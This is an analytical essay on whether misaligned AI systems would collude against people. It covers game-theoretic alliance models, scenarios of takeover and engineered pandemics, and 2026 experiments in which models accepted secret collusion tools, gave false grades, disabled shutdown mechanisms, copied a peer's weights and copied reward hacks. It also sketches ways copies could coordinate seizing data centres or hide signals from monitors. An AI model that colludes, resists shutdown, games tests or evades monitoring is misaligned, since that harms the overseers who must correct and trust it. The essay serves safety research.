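But a self-regarding aim unites copies if "I" refers to something they share. If every instance thinks "I don't want to be retrained" and takes "I" to mean the model, they all want the same thing. Kulveit lists several things that could count as the individual, so it is unclear what "I" would refer to. Developers could also give copies common aims by accident if they train teams of instances on a shared reward. Shulman adds that even a selfish agent has a reason to make its copies care about one another. If A is about to be copied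 into B and C and cares equally about both, A will do best if B and C care equally about each other too. Barnett may be right about copies' aims, but nobody has shown which kind of aim advanced training produces.

His remaining objection is that decision theory misses what makes coordination difficult, which is synchronising messages and effort without waste. He thinks this difficulty is why very large organisations become inefficient. Ballestero and colleagues' experiment partly supports him. When it rewarded matching answers, instances of the same model matched 72% of the time without communicating, compared with 31% for people. When it rewarded different answers, the instances still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Similarly, two copies that had to seize different data centres might both choose the largest.

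Exchanging short messages would solve that problem. Each copy could flip a coin 20 times, read the result as a binary number and send it to the other, and the copy with the higher number would take the larger data centre. They would tie about once in a million attempts. Barnett is right that copies need to communicate, but agents that already work in teams have channels to do so.

Decision theory still matters because it affects whether selfish copies are willing to cooperate. In Kundu and colleagues' games, most models went from always defecting to always cooperating without communicating. The comparison with large organisations holds only partly. Companies lose effort to slow communication and to employees whose goals differ from their employer's. Copies with a shared world-regarding goal would avoid the conflicts of interest, but someone would still have to read a million reports and act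 on them. Developers can make coordination harder by denying instances a common memory and monitoring their messages, although copies that share internal concepts may find it easier to hide a signal in ordinary text.

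## Whether AI systems with different goals would join forces

A bank that doesn't fully trust its AI system could buy a second one from another developer to check the first one's work. If both turn out to be misaligned, the bank may still be safe, because a system whose goal is to gain computing power has no obvious reason to cover for one whose goal is to close complaints. The bank could also promise each system a reward for exposing the other. Some people hope to control very capable AI systems this way until researchers learn to align them.

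This works only if the systems are misaligned in different ways. Copies of one model might be misaligned in the same way, and even models from different developers tend to make similar mistakes. Even if the bank's two systems have different goals, each might still gain more from an alliance against the bank than from reporting the other.

### Rivals with a common interest

In the winter of 1884–85, European governments that distrusted one another met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming land in Africa. No African ruler took part. The governments' rivalry didn't stop them from dividing up most of the continent before several of them went to war thirty years later.

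A common-sense explanation is that strong parties can bargain with one another more easily than with weak ones. A weak king who offered France help against Britain might see a French envoy twice a year, while British and French diplomats met constantly, so France could give up the king's offer in exchange for something better from Britain. Advanced AI systems could likewise exchange thousands of proposals in the time a person needs to read one. Even without any loyalty to each other, they would keep finding deals that people were too slow to hear about or improve on.

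Weak parties sometimes benefit from a rivalry between stronger ones. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer state to a shared border, though it lost a good deal of territory to both. People would start from a better position than Siam did, since they own the data centres and decide which AI systems may communicate. That advantage shrinks as they let AI do more of the work of running the data centres and controlling communication.

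It might seem that two systems which each want the whole world have nothing to offer each other. Suppose they can either stay under human control until someone switches them off, or take over together and toss a coin for the world. Let a system value its own control of the world at 1 and being switched off at 0. If it is indifferent to its partner's projects, its partner's control is also worth 0, and the coin toss is worth

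$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The coin toss is worth nothing to a system only if its partner's goal is the exact opposite of its own, so that the partner's control is worth −1. A system that wants computing power and one that wants complaints closed may compete for the same resources, but their goals aren't opposites. Developers could try to train pairs of systems with opposite goals, but that would take much finer control over goals than anyone has now, and a developer who had it could probably align the systems instead.

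Some of the systems might also side with people. Developers try hard to make AI systems care about human life, so if there were twenty advanced systems, it would be odd if none of them did. One might want people to survive without ever feeling pleasure, and another might want them to survive in constant bliss. Neither would be aligned, but they could easily agree that people should survive. The systems that don't care about people at all may have no shared goal like this and may cooperate only while it suits each of them.

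This is a good reason to expect at least two coalitions instead of one, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge. A coalition of partly aligned systems might win and then run the world on a compromise among its members, in which people survive but decide very little.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent such alliances by design. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates an argument from a 2019 report about the conditions under which AI systems could collude, or secretly coordinate against the people they work for. (The idea is older still. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged its publication around 1990.)

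| | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | The plot survives | The plot fails |
| Backgrounds and aims | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Limited to a few channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to the others | Made once, mostly out of sight |
| Knowledge of all this | Shared | Not shared |

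Suppose a bank wants to rewrite its payment software. One system proposes the changes, and five critics from different developers look for flaws before a person decides. The bank resets every system after each task and prevents them from messaging each other. If the first system hides a back door in the code, it survives only if all five critics keep quiet. No critic can tell what the others will do, or whether the bank planted the back door as a test. If each critic independently keeps quiet half the time, the chance that the back door survives is $0.5^5$, or about 3%.

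*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds that a sensible organisation would want most of these arrangements anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics produce better answers.

Critics object that if cooperating would benefit all of twenty systems much smarter than their designers, the systems would probably find a way to do it that the designers had missed. That may be true of many arrangements, but Drexler's argument requires only that some resist collusion, and the objection doesn't show that none can.

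It is less clear how many real deployments would meet the conditions. Five critics whose errors overlap, as those of Kohli's judges did, may offer less protection than five independent ones. If all five always acted alike, the back door would survive half the time. Language models also learn from much of the same text, which makes it hard to keep them ignorant of their general situation. And many businesses want agents that remember past work and negotiate with other companies' agents over the internet, where nobody controls all the channels. The argument gives a careful developer a good way to get answers from systems it doesn't trust, but it offers much less protection against systems that careless developers have already released.

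### Whether rivals would have to fight

A more drastic reason to doubt an alliance is that its members may eventually have to destroy each other. If one system wants to cover the planet with computers and another wants something else there, each threatens the other as well as people. On this view, many misaligned systems would fight until only one was left.

Waiting would be dangerous for a misaligned system, because new rivals would keep arriving. Suppose a system has a probability $p$ of overpowering people and would then have to win a fight among $n$ equally matched systems, including itself. Its overall chance is $p/n$. It starts alone, with $p$ at 1%. If $p$ doubles every year while $n$ grows by half, then after three years its chance is 8%/3.4, or about 2.4%, so waiting has improved its odds. If $p$ grows by half every year while $n$ doubles, its chance falls to 3.4%/8, or about 0.4%.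 In that case it should attack immediately, even though it will almost certainly fail. A series of such failed attacks would warn people of the danger, and whenever one system came close to winning, its rivals would have a reason to help people stop it.

Two AI systems that both want the planet could divide it. Fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over, so there is usually a split that both would prefer to a fight. The political scientist James Fearon made this point about human wars in 1995. Two of his explanations for why states fight anyway were that they hide how strong they are and that they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Whether AI systems would have to fight depends largely on whether they could solve these problems better than states have.

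### A worked example

Suppose two misaligned systems have a 60% chance of taking over if they work together. Success is worth 100 in total, and failure is worth nothing. If they then share the prize equally and peacefully, the alliance is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 to each. If they later fight over the prize and destroy half of it, the alliance is worth only 0.6 × 25 = 15 to each.

Either system could inform on its partner instead. People have promised an informer a reward worth 20, but they might not keep the promise. A system that thinks they are 50% likely to keep it values the promise at 10, and one that thinks they are 90% likely to keep it values it at 18. All these numbers are invented, but they show which assumptions matter.

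| | Promise half trusted (10) | Promise 90% trusted (18) |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies would share in peace (30)** | Ally | Ally |
| **Allies would fight later (15)** | Ally | Inform |

Informing is the better choice only when the systems distrust each other and trust people. More generally, let $s$ be the chance that the allies would share peacefully and $q$ the trust they place in the promise. The alliance is better if

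$$15 + 15s > 20q.$$

If the systems trust people 90%, they would choose an alliance with each other when the chance of sharing peacefully is above 20%. Even if they trust people completely, a chance above one in three is enough. If their allies were certain to share peacefully, people would have to offer more than 33 to win over systems that trusted them 90%, and more than 60 to win over systems that trusted them 50%.

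However, this assumes that each system can rely on its partner to stay loyal before the takeover. If the partner informs, the loyal system gets nothing. Suppose the allies would share in peace and trust people's promise 90%. Loyalty then pays only if the chance $r$ that the partner is loyal satisfies

$$30r > 18, \quad \text{or} \quad r > 60\%.$$

Two AI systems could both prefer an alliance and still inform on each other because neither was sure of its partner. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted away by a hare. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a hunter who is sure of the others has no reason to leave. Keeping AI systems from communicating, as Drexler recommends, is therefore useful because it makes it harder for them to reassure each other.

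Large alliances are also less attractive to each member. If twenty equally strong systems had to join to get the same 60% chance, each would expect only 3 from a peaceful split. Even a promise it only half trusted would be worth more than three times as much.

### What could bind the allies

AI systems that want to join forces must first agree on how to divide what they gain. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even extremely intelligent systems might fail to agree. Suppose one system believes that partners should split equally, while the other believes it deserves 70% because it supplied most of the computing power. If both have committed to refusing anything less, their demands add up to 120% of the prize. Both rules are reasonable, and intelligence alone doesn't determine which one the systems should use.

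People differ in what they consider a fair offer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students were usually between 42% and 48%, but the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. AI systems trained separately by different developers could also end up with different ideas of fairness. These differences might prevent an alliance, but the Center on Long-Term Risk worries mainly that such systems could fight catastrophic wars when they fail to agree. Such a war could easily kill people.

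Once the allies have agreed, each has to trust the other to keep its word when it no longer needs to. They couldn't rely on courts to enforce an agreement to overthrow the government. AI systems might instead be able to inspect each other's code to see whether a promise was sincere. With today's models, they would mostly be inspecting weights, and researchers can't yet reliably read a model's intentions from weights. A dishonest system could also show its partner one set of weights and run another.

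Merging would remove the need for promises. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AI systems with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with missed opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs, but it makes it harder for the owners to ensure that managers and staff serve their interests. Dai suggested that merging might suit AI systems much better than companies, because two systems could create a third to act for both. In the simplest version, if $U_A$ and $U_B$ measure how much systems A and B like an outcome, the new system maximises

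$$U = k\,U_A + (1-k)\,U_B,$$

where $k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects A's bargaining power. Once the new system is in charge, there are no longer two allies who could fight over the prize, so in the worked example the alliance would be worth 30 to each.

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post by Dai, considers what this would mean for people. Robin Hanson had argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the machines kept peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Machines that could merge wouldn't need those laws, so they would have no reason of their own to preserve them. Dai also points out that a system that lets people correct it or shut it down would have great difficulty merging with one that doesn't. If merging is a big advantage, the safer system may be outcompeted.

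Nobody knows how to merge the goals of two neural networks. Whatever goals a network has are probably mixed up with everything else it has learned, so there may be no separate utility function to extract. Advanced systems might find a way to merge their goals anyway, or developers might build systems whose goals are easier to separate.

### The deal in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario of an AI race, describes an alliance between Agent-5, which belongs to an American company, and DeepCent-2, which belongs to a Chinese one. Both systems are misaligned, and their goals differ.

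1. In 2028, DeepCent-2 recognises that Agent-5 is quietly gathering power. The two agree to support each other's interests against people.
2. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries rush to put AI in their armed forces.
3. In 2029, the two governments negotiate an end to the arms race. At the AI systems' suggestion, they agree to replace both systems with Consensus-1, which the two systems design together and which is supposed to serve both countries.
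4. The governments make the replacement under international monitoring.
5. Consensus-1 in fact serves a compromise between the two AI systems' goals. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The two systems don't have to trust each other while Consensus-1 replaces them, because the replacement happens gradually on both sides. If one side broke the agreement when 30% of its computers were running Consensus-1, it would have to fight that 30% as well as all of its rival's computers. A side could hide some data centres, but Consensus-1 would look for them.

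This protection is weakest before any computers run the new system, and it is useless if Consensus-1 has the wrong goals. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, questions how DeepCent-2 could check the design if Agent-5 were much more capable. The two would also have to extract their values and combine them before people became suspicious or someone built a stronger AI. Gatlen's intuition is that there is about a 90% chance this would take even Agent-5 more than a year.

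Gatlen describes a simpler contract. Suppose a conflict would have a 50% chance of destroying both systems, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent's system in control. They could instead hold a lottery with a 20% chance of deleting Agent-5 and an 80% chance of deleting its rival. This would double each system's chance of taking control. But someone would have to delete the loser, which would have a strong reason to resist, so the two systems would still need to trust each other.

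In the AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the American system Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights so that it can approach a misaligned system in China. The two guard against betrayal by combining hundreds of thousands of their instances into one organisation. Months later they estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they offer a deal to Elara-3, an aligned American system. Under the deal, the Chinese system gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the last quarter for the United States and its allies.

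People survive in this version because they have a capable negotiator and the misaligned systems would probably lose a war. But people still give up three-quarters of space in the deal, because Elara-3 won't risk the deaths a war would cause, and the other two know it. People with an aligned system negotiating for them may still not get a good deal.

Scenarios like these can show that a plan is coherent, but not that it is likely. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought events in the later scenario were a bit too fast and too optimistic. The deal in *AI 2027* also depends heavily on people, who have to put AI in charge of their weapons and then install a successor they can't understand, and who could refuse at either point.

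### Whether people would see an alliance coming

Barnett accepts that some AI systems will eventually coordinate much better than people do, but expects this ability to improve gradually. Current systems can't merge. If later ones get better at working together gradually, people should see control becoming more concentrated, notice the harm while it is still limited and have time to respond. Barnett also expects people to hand over control of the world when AI systems are only modestly better than people at coordinating. At that stage, most systems would still do better by trading than by fighting. Some groups of people already coordinate much better than others, and they don't usually overthrow the government.

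Gradual progress can still be fast, particularly if AI systems take over AI research. A gradual change in ability can also cause a sudden change in behaviour. In the worked example with 90% trust in people, informing is the better choice as long as the chance of peaceful sharing is below 20%. Suppose better ways of checking promises raise this chance steadily from 10% to 30% over two years. For the first year, the systems would keep informing on each other, and people would conclude that their safeguards worked. After that, the chance would exceed 20% and an alliance would become the better choice.

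People might also notice that AI systems were getting better at making deals and committing to them, and welcome it. Companies would pay for agents that could negotiate a contract in seconds and prove that they would keep it. The same skills would help the agents form an alliance against their owners.

Barnett's argument is still a good one if people test how well AI systems can coordinate instead of waiting for a plot. In the example, someone who measured the chance of peaceful sharing each month would see it approaching 20% long before anything went wrong. A real test might not be able to measure it, since a misaligned system would have a reason to perform badly.

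### Paying AI systems to side with people

In the worked example, people can make informing more attractive by offering a larger or more believable reward. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes doing both. An AI system that admitted it was misaligned would immediately get something harmless, such as time to run in a secure environment or a donation to a cause it cared about. A system that helped people when it could have helped a takeover would get a much larger reward later, once people had solved alignment and were rich enough to provide it. By then, people would also have better tools for finding out what the system had really done.

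Ordinary training can't replace these payments. If developers rewarded a model for confessing during training, it would learn to confess whether or not it was misaligned. Training also corrects only behaviour that developers can detect, while a later payment could reward a system for passing up a betrayal that nobody would have noticed in time.

Such a promise would appeal most to systems with limited wants. If a trillion dollars would satisfy a system completely, it has little reason to risk a takeover once people have credibly promised it that much. A system that always wants more would need a far larger offer. One suggestion is to give a system control of 10% of all future resources if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. People might find it hard to promise that much, and even harder to actually hand it over.

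The size of the reward also depends on how much one system can do. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* derives a condition for when helping people is the better choice:

$$Rw > (T - R)\,d + B\,(1 - w).$$

Here $R$ is the value of the reward people offer the system, $w$ is the chance that people win even if it betrays them, and $d$ is how much its betrayal lowers their chance of winning. $T$ is what a takeover by other AI systems would be worth to it, and $B$ is anything extra those systems offer for its help. Suppose $R$ is 20, $w$ is 70%, $d$ is 1 percentage point and $T$ is 50. If the other systems offer nothing extra, the system compares 14 with 0.3 and helps people. They would have to offer more than about 45 to get its help instead. So a fairly small offer may win over a system that can do little by itself. Winning over a pair that could take over together, like the one in the worked example,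 would take a much larger offer.

The system also has to decide whom to believe. An AI system at about human level might be unable to take over even with the help of every other existing system. It would then be relying on some unknown future AI to repay it, and people who had made a public promise might seem safer. Two superhuman systems that already knew each other could communicate secretly and perhaps prove their intentions, and the proposal concedes that they might well prefer a deal with each other.

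After winning, people would have several reasons to break their promise, including that they no longer needed the help. They could make the promise more believable by setting money aside now, publishing the terms where future models would learn about them, and promptly paying the small rewards for confessions. None of this would bind a later government, but a record of kept promises could still matter a good deal. In the worked example, with allies who would fight later, informing becomes the better choice once trust in people rises above 75%.

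A reward for informing could also encourage false accusations. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the US government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other for misalignment. Agent-4 has already deleted the clearest evidence against itself, and it points out everything suspicious that Elara-3 has done. The human experts can't be sure which to believe. People would therefore have to reward only evidence they could check themselves, such as the lines of code that hide a back door.

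## Experiments on AI agents acting together

A bank that wants two AI systems to check each other could first plant a fault in one system's work and see whether the other reports it. Several groups of researchers ran roughly this kind of experiment in 2026. In some, nearly every agent colluded or cheated, but how much that matters depends on what the researchers had told the agents beforehand.

### What the researchers told the agents

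When agents collude because a researcher instructed them to, the experiment shows that they can collude, and perhaps how much harm they can do, but not that they would start a coalition themselves. Such experiments are more relevant to an AI-enabled coup, in which somebody would give the order. Premise 3 has to hold without such an order, so the better evidence comes from experiments that offer agents a chance to collude and let them decline, or that give them no hint and record what they do.

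None of these experiments tests whether agents share a long-term aim of gaining power. The agents play for points, try to pass a test or try to keep another agent running, and they can act only until the task ends. An agent that helps a partner win a card game may not care about anything after the game, whereas members of a takeover coalition might have to work for years towards an outcome that none of them could reach alone.

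### Instructed pairs and private channels

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of AI agents shared jobs such as scheduling meetings, dividing up software tasks and transferring patients between hospitals. The agents exchanged messages for several rounds, and then each chose its actions. In the control condition, every agent could read every message. In another condition, two agents also had a private channel and were told to maximise their own combined reward. The researchers also tested the private channel with only the ordinary instructions to help the team.

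To see whether the pair profited, they calculated each agent's regret, which is the best reward it could have had, given what the others did, minus the reward it actually got. The pair's advantage is then

$$\text{advantage} = \text{average regret of the other agents} - \text{average regret of the pair}.$$

A separate AI model read the messages and scored them for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

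| Change from the control condition | Instructed pairs | Uninstructed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage rose | 15 of 19 models | 11 of 19 models |
| Collusion score rose by at least 1 | 15 of 19 models | 2 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues call the behaviour in the last column "unprompted collusion", but the evidence for it is weak. If the private channel made no difference, and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, then 11 or more of the 19 would rise about 32% of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time. The experiment also couldn't fully separate secrecy from extra communication, so the uninstructed pairs may have done better simply because they could exchange more messages. In one private exchange, an agent told its partner which task it was taking and suggested that they avoid duplicating work, which is ordinary teamwork.

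The instructed coalitions help show how much damage colluding agents could do. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually benefited, while coalitions of department agents sometimes failed because they controlled too little. Some agents agreed in writing to collude but then took actions that didn't carry out the plan, so judging by their messages alone would have exaggerated the danger. Most teams consisted of copies of a single model, and each agent acted only once per job, so the experiments didn't cover the long periods over which real partners build or lose trust.

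### An unfair offer to competing agents

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents secret tools for colluding, which the agents could refuse, in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players compete for apples that grow only if somebody keeps a shared river clean.

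The researchers offered an agent one of two tools: a secret channel to another player, or secret strategic hints for the two of them. They told the agent that the tool was unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner accepted too. An agent could refuse without penalty.

Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. Zeng and Rudzicz then changed the wording of the offer and, for comparison, offered a strategy tool that was fair and open to every player. The table gives acceptance rates for five of the larger models. The first three columns of figures are for the secret channel.

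| Model | Offer says "unfair" | Neutral wording | Offer raises ethical concerns | Fair tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 accepted almost any tool, fair or unfair, until the offer raised ethical concerns. This looks at least as much like general compliance with whoever runs the game as like a tendency to collude against the other players. Compliance can't explain all the results, though, because with neutral wording Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the secret tools in 49% to 100% of cases and harmless tools in at most 37%. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutrally worded offer. The results with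 neutral wording matter because anyone trying to recruit an agent into a plot would have no reason to call the plot unfair.

The agents also had instructions to maximise their survival and points. Without those instructions, GPT-4.1 accepted the strategic hints 14% of the time, down from 100%, but it still always accepted the secret channel. Removing the instructions did not change what any of the study's eight open-weight models accepted or refused.

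Accepting the offer didn't always lead to an alliance. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers produced a working alliance. This is a small example of Drexler's point that mixing different systems makes collusion fragile, though GPT-4.1 could have succeeded by choosing a different partner.

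Zeng and Rudzicz used only small open-weight models to study what happened after an alliance formed. In Liar's Bar, the challenge rate of agents with the secret channel fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. Roughly three-quarters of their 1,869 messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. The agents wrote these messages themselves, so this is better evidence than the results for the strategic hints, which were explicit instructions to partners not to challenge each other.

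Competitors can therefore make a pact and profit from it when someone gives them a channel for communicating, lists the possible partners and asks both sides for consent. AI systems planning a takeover would have to arrange all of that themselves.

### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter, Nicholas Crispino and colleagues, tested whether AI agents would protect another AI agent from shutdown without being offered anything in return. Each agent had a routine job at a fictional AI company, and documents or a stored memory described how well it had worked with the other agent, its "peer". Doing the job properly would lead to the peer's shutdown. In one scenario, the agent had to grade a peer whose financial results were bad enough to trigger the shutdown. In another, it had to move recent files off a server that was about to close and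 leave behind an older file, which contained the peer's weights.

Fortune (2026) described the study in April as a working paper on seven models. The version in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) covers eight, including Claude Opus 4.5. All eight protected peers in at least some trials, by giving false grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism, copying weights to another server or behaving well only when they expected to be watched.

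*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in 99.7% of trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a peer it had worked well with, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. These are the highest rates, each from a particular task, so they don't mean that a typical model nearly always protects a typical peer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the job openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal is still a failure to follow instructions, but it lets the human supervisor see the problem and give the job to someone else.

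The agents had a record of how far they could trust each peer. A good peer scored 9.5 out of 10, and a bad peer, with which the agent had a history of failed or hostile dealings, scored 2.1. Every model in the April paper gave some protection even to bad peers, though it protected good ones more.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the models, found the same trend in most scenarios, but the size of the effect was less consistent. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team then reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged setup and also got results that differed from their original ones. Google may have altered the model in the meantime, so the 99.7% figure is probably not a good guide to how it behaves now.

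Models also protected themselves more when their context included information about a peer. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner" if Gemini were gone. Yang's follow-up, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, presented at ICML 2026, tested this more directly. Four models made shutdown decisions about themselves with no peer mentioned, about themselves with a peer mentioned, and about a peer.

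| Model | Study | Protected itself, no peer | Protected itself, peer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* | 1% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | Yang | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yang | 2% | 83% |

Yang also tested Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, and sorts the four models' responses into overriding the shutdown, refusing on principle and complying fully. The follow-up therefore supports the claim that a peer's presence has an effect, but not the claim that every model protects its peers.

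### Rival explanations of peer-preservation

Potter has replied to critics that the term "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026). The outcome may be all that matters to a bank that uses one AI system to grade another, because inflated grades are a problem whatever their cause. The motive matters more for predicting a takeover, because a model that sides with AI systems against people would be a natural member of a coalition, while one that is averse to deleting files would not.

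John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai expected the result, because models learn from human writing and people tend to protect one another. If models are imitating human loyalty, they should protect human colleagues too. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* tested this by replacing the AI peer with an employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Across four models, the agents protected the employee about as much as they had protected the AI. The samples were too small to rule out a modest difference, but this is the best evidence against AI systems having a special loyalty to one another.

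Critics also suspected that the models recognised a simulation and played a part in it. The scenarios lend this some support, because the fictional company was called OpenBrain, the name of the American company in *AI 2027*. A model that had learned from discussions of *AI 2027* might well have recognised the kind of story it was in. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested how 15 models handle decisions about their own shutdown, replacement or restriction, offers some evidence against this explanation. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of resistance only from 68% to 60%. However, an agent can play a part whether or not it has been told that it is in an evaluation.

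Unclear instructions could explain some of the behaviour. Google DeepMind researchers found in March 2026 that models almost stopped resisting their own shutdown when the prompt no longer stressed how important their goal was, according to Kahn. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, said that its prompts contained no such language, but some of its tasks were still open to interpretation. An agent told to free up space on a server might reasonably think it harmless to save a copy elsewhere first. Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation when an agent told to move only recent files moves an old one, and it doesn't explain a false grade at all.

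A reluctance to destroy things explains the copied files better than solidarity among agents does. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In another, a budget cut threatened either the agent or an ordinary software tool. Agents resisted the cut in 51% of runs when it would remove them and in 64% when it would remove the tool, which solidarity would not explain.

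Zhang and colleagues also found some behaviour that looks more self-interested. Agents helping to build a monitoring system did dishonest work in 21% of runs when the system would watch them, compared with 7% when it would watch another AI agent or a human employee. Here too, the agents treated other AI systems much as they treated people.

Several of these explanations are probably true at once, and their importance probably varies by model and task. Reluctance to destroy things can't easily explain Yang's results, since an agent's own shutdown destroys just as much when no peer is around. Imitation and role-play fit the results better, because a model is more likely to portray loyalty in a story with two partners than in a story with one character. Neither explanation would make the behaviour harmless, since a model could imitate a loyal conspirator as easily as a loyal colleague. But if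 models are loyal to people as well, they would also have a reason to side with people.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also go wrong together by copying one another, even without any loyalty. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked in. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and predictions before running them.

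Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke explicit instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. After the first round, agents could read their teammates' submissions from the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

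This comparison alone doesn't prove that the agents were copying, because a problem that tempted one agent would probably have tempted its teammates too. To rule this out, Vaid ran other experiments, writing the record in advance and changing only the number of accepted cheats in it.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
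| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used for most of the experiments, often cheated here even without an example. The cause seems to be a single sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that sentence, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Some of the cheating was therefore a response to mixed messages from the people in charge, since the rules forbade the cheat but the instructions said the system would accept it.

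The example gave agents both permission to cheat and a method. Marking the cheat as accepted made agents much more likely to copy it, which suggests that they took acceptance as permission. But even rejected code showed agents how to pass the test. In an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and no agent's work carried a label. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. On the first of two programming problems, the overall rate of cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On the second problem, which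 accounted for a third of the observations, no agent cheated. Whether cheating spreads evidently depends a lot on the task, and two tasks are too few to tell how often it would spread.

Four other OpenAI models and two small open-weight models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for Anthropic's models in general, because Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

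Each of these agents cheated to pass its own test and gained nothing when its neighbours cheated, so they were not a coalition. By contrast, the OpenAI agents in a real incident in July 2026 helped one another. The experiments are still relevant to premise 3 because they show how a fault can reach many agents without being in their weights. Models from different developers already make similar mistakes, and a shared record of past work gives them another way to fail together.

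Copying may be easier to interrupt than a hidden aim trained into the weights. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared without the old conversation.

Honest agents could also slow the spread of cheating. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, one unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% for an unlabelled one.

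## The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

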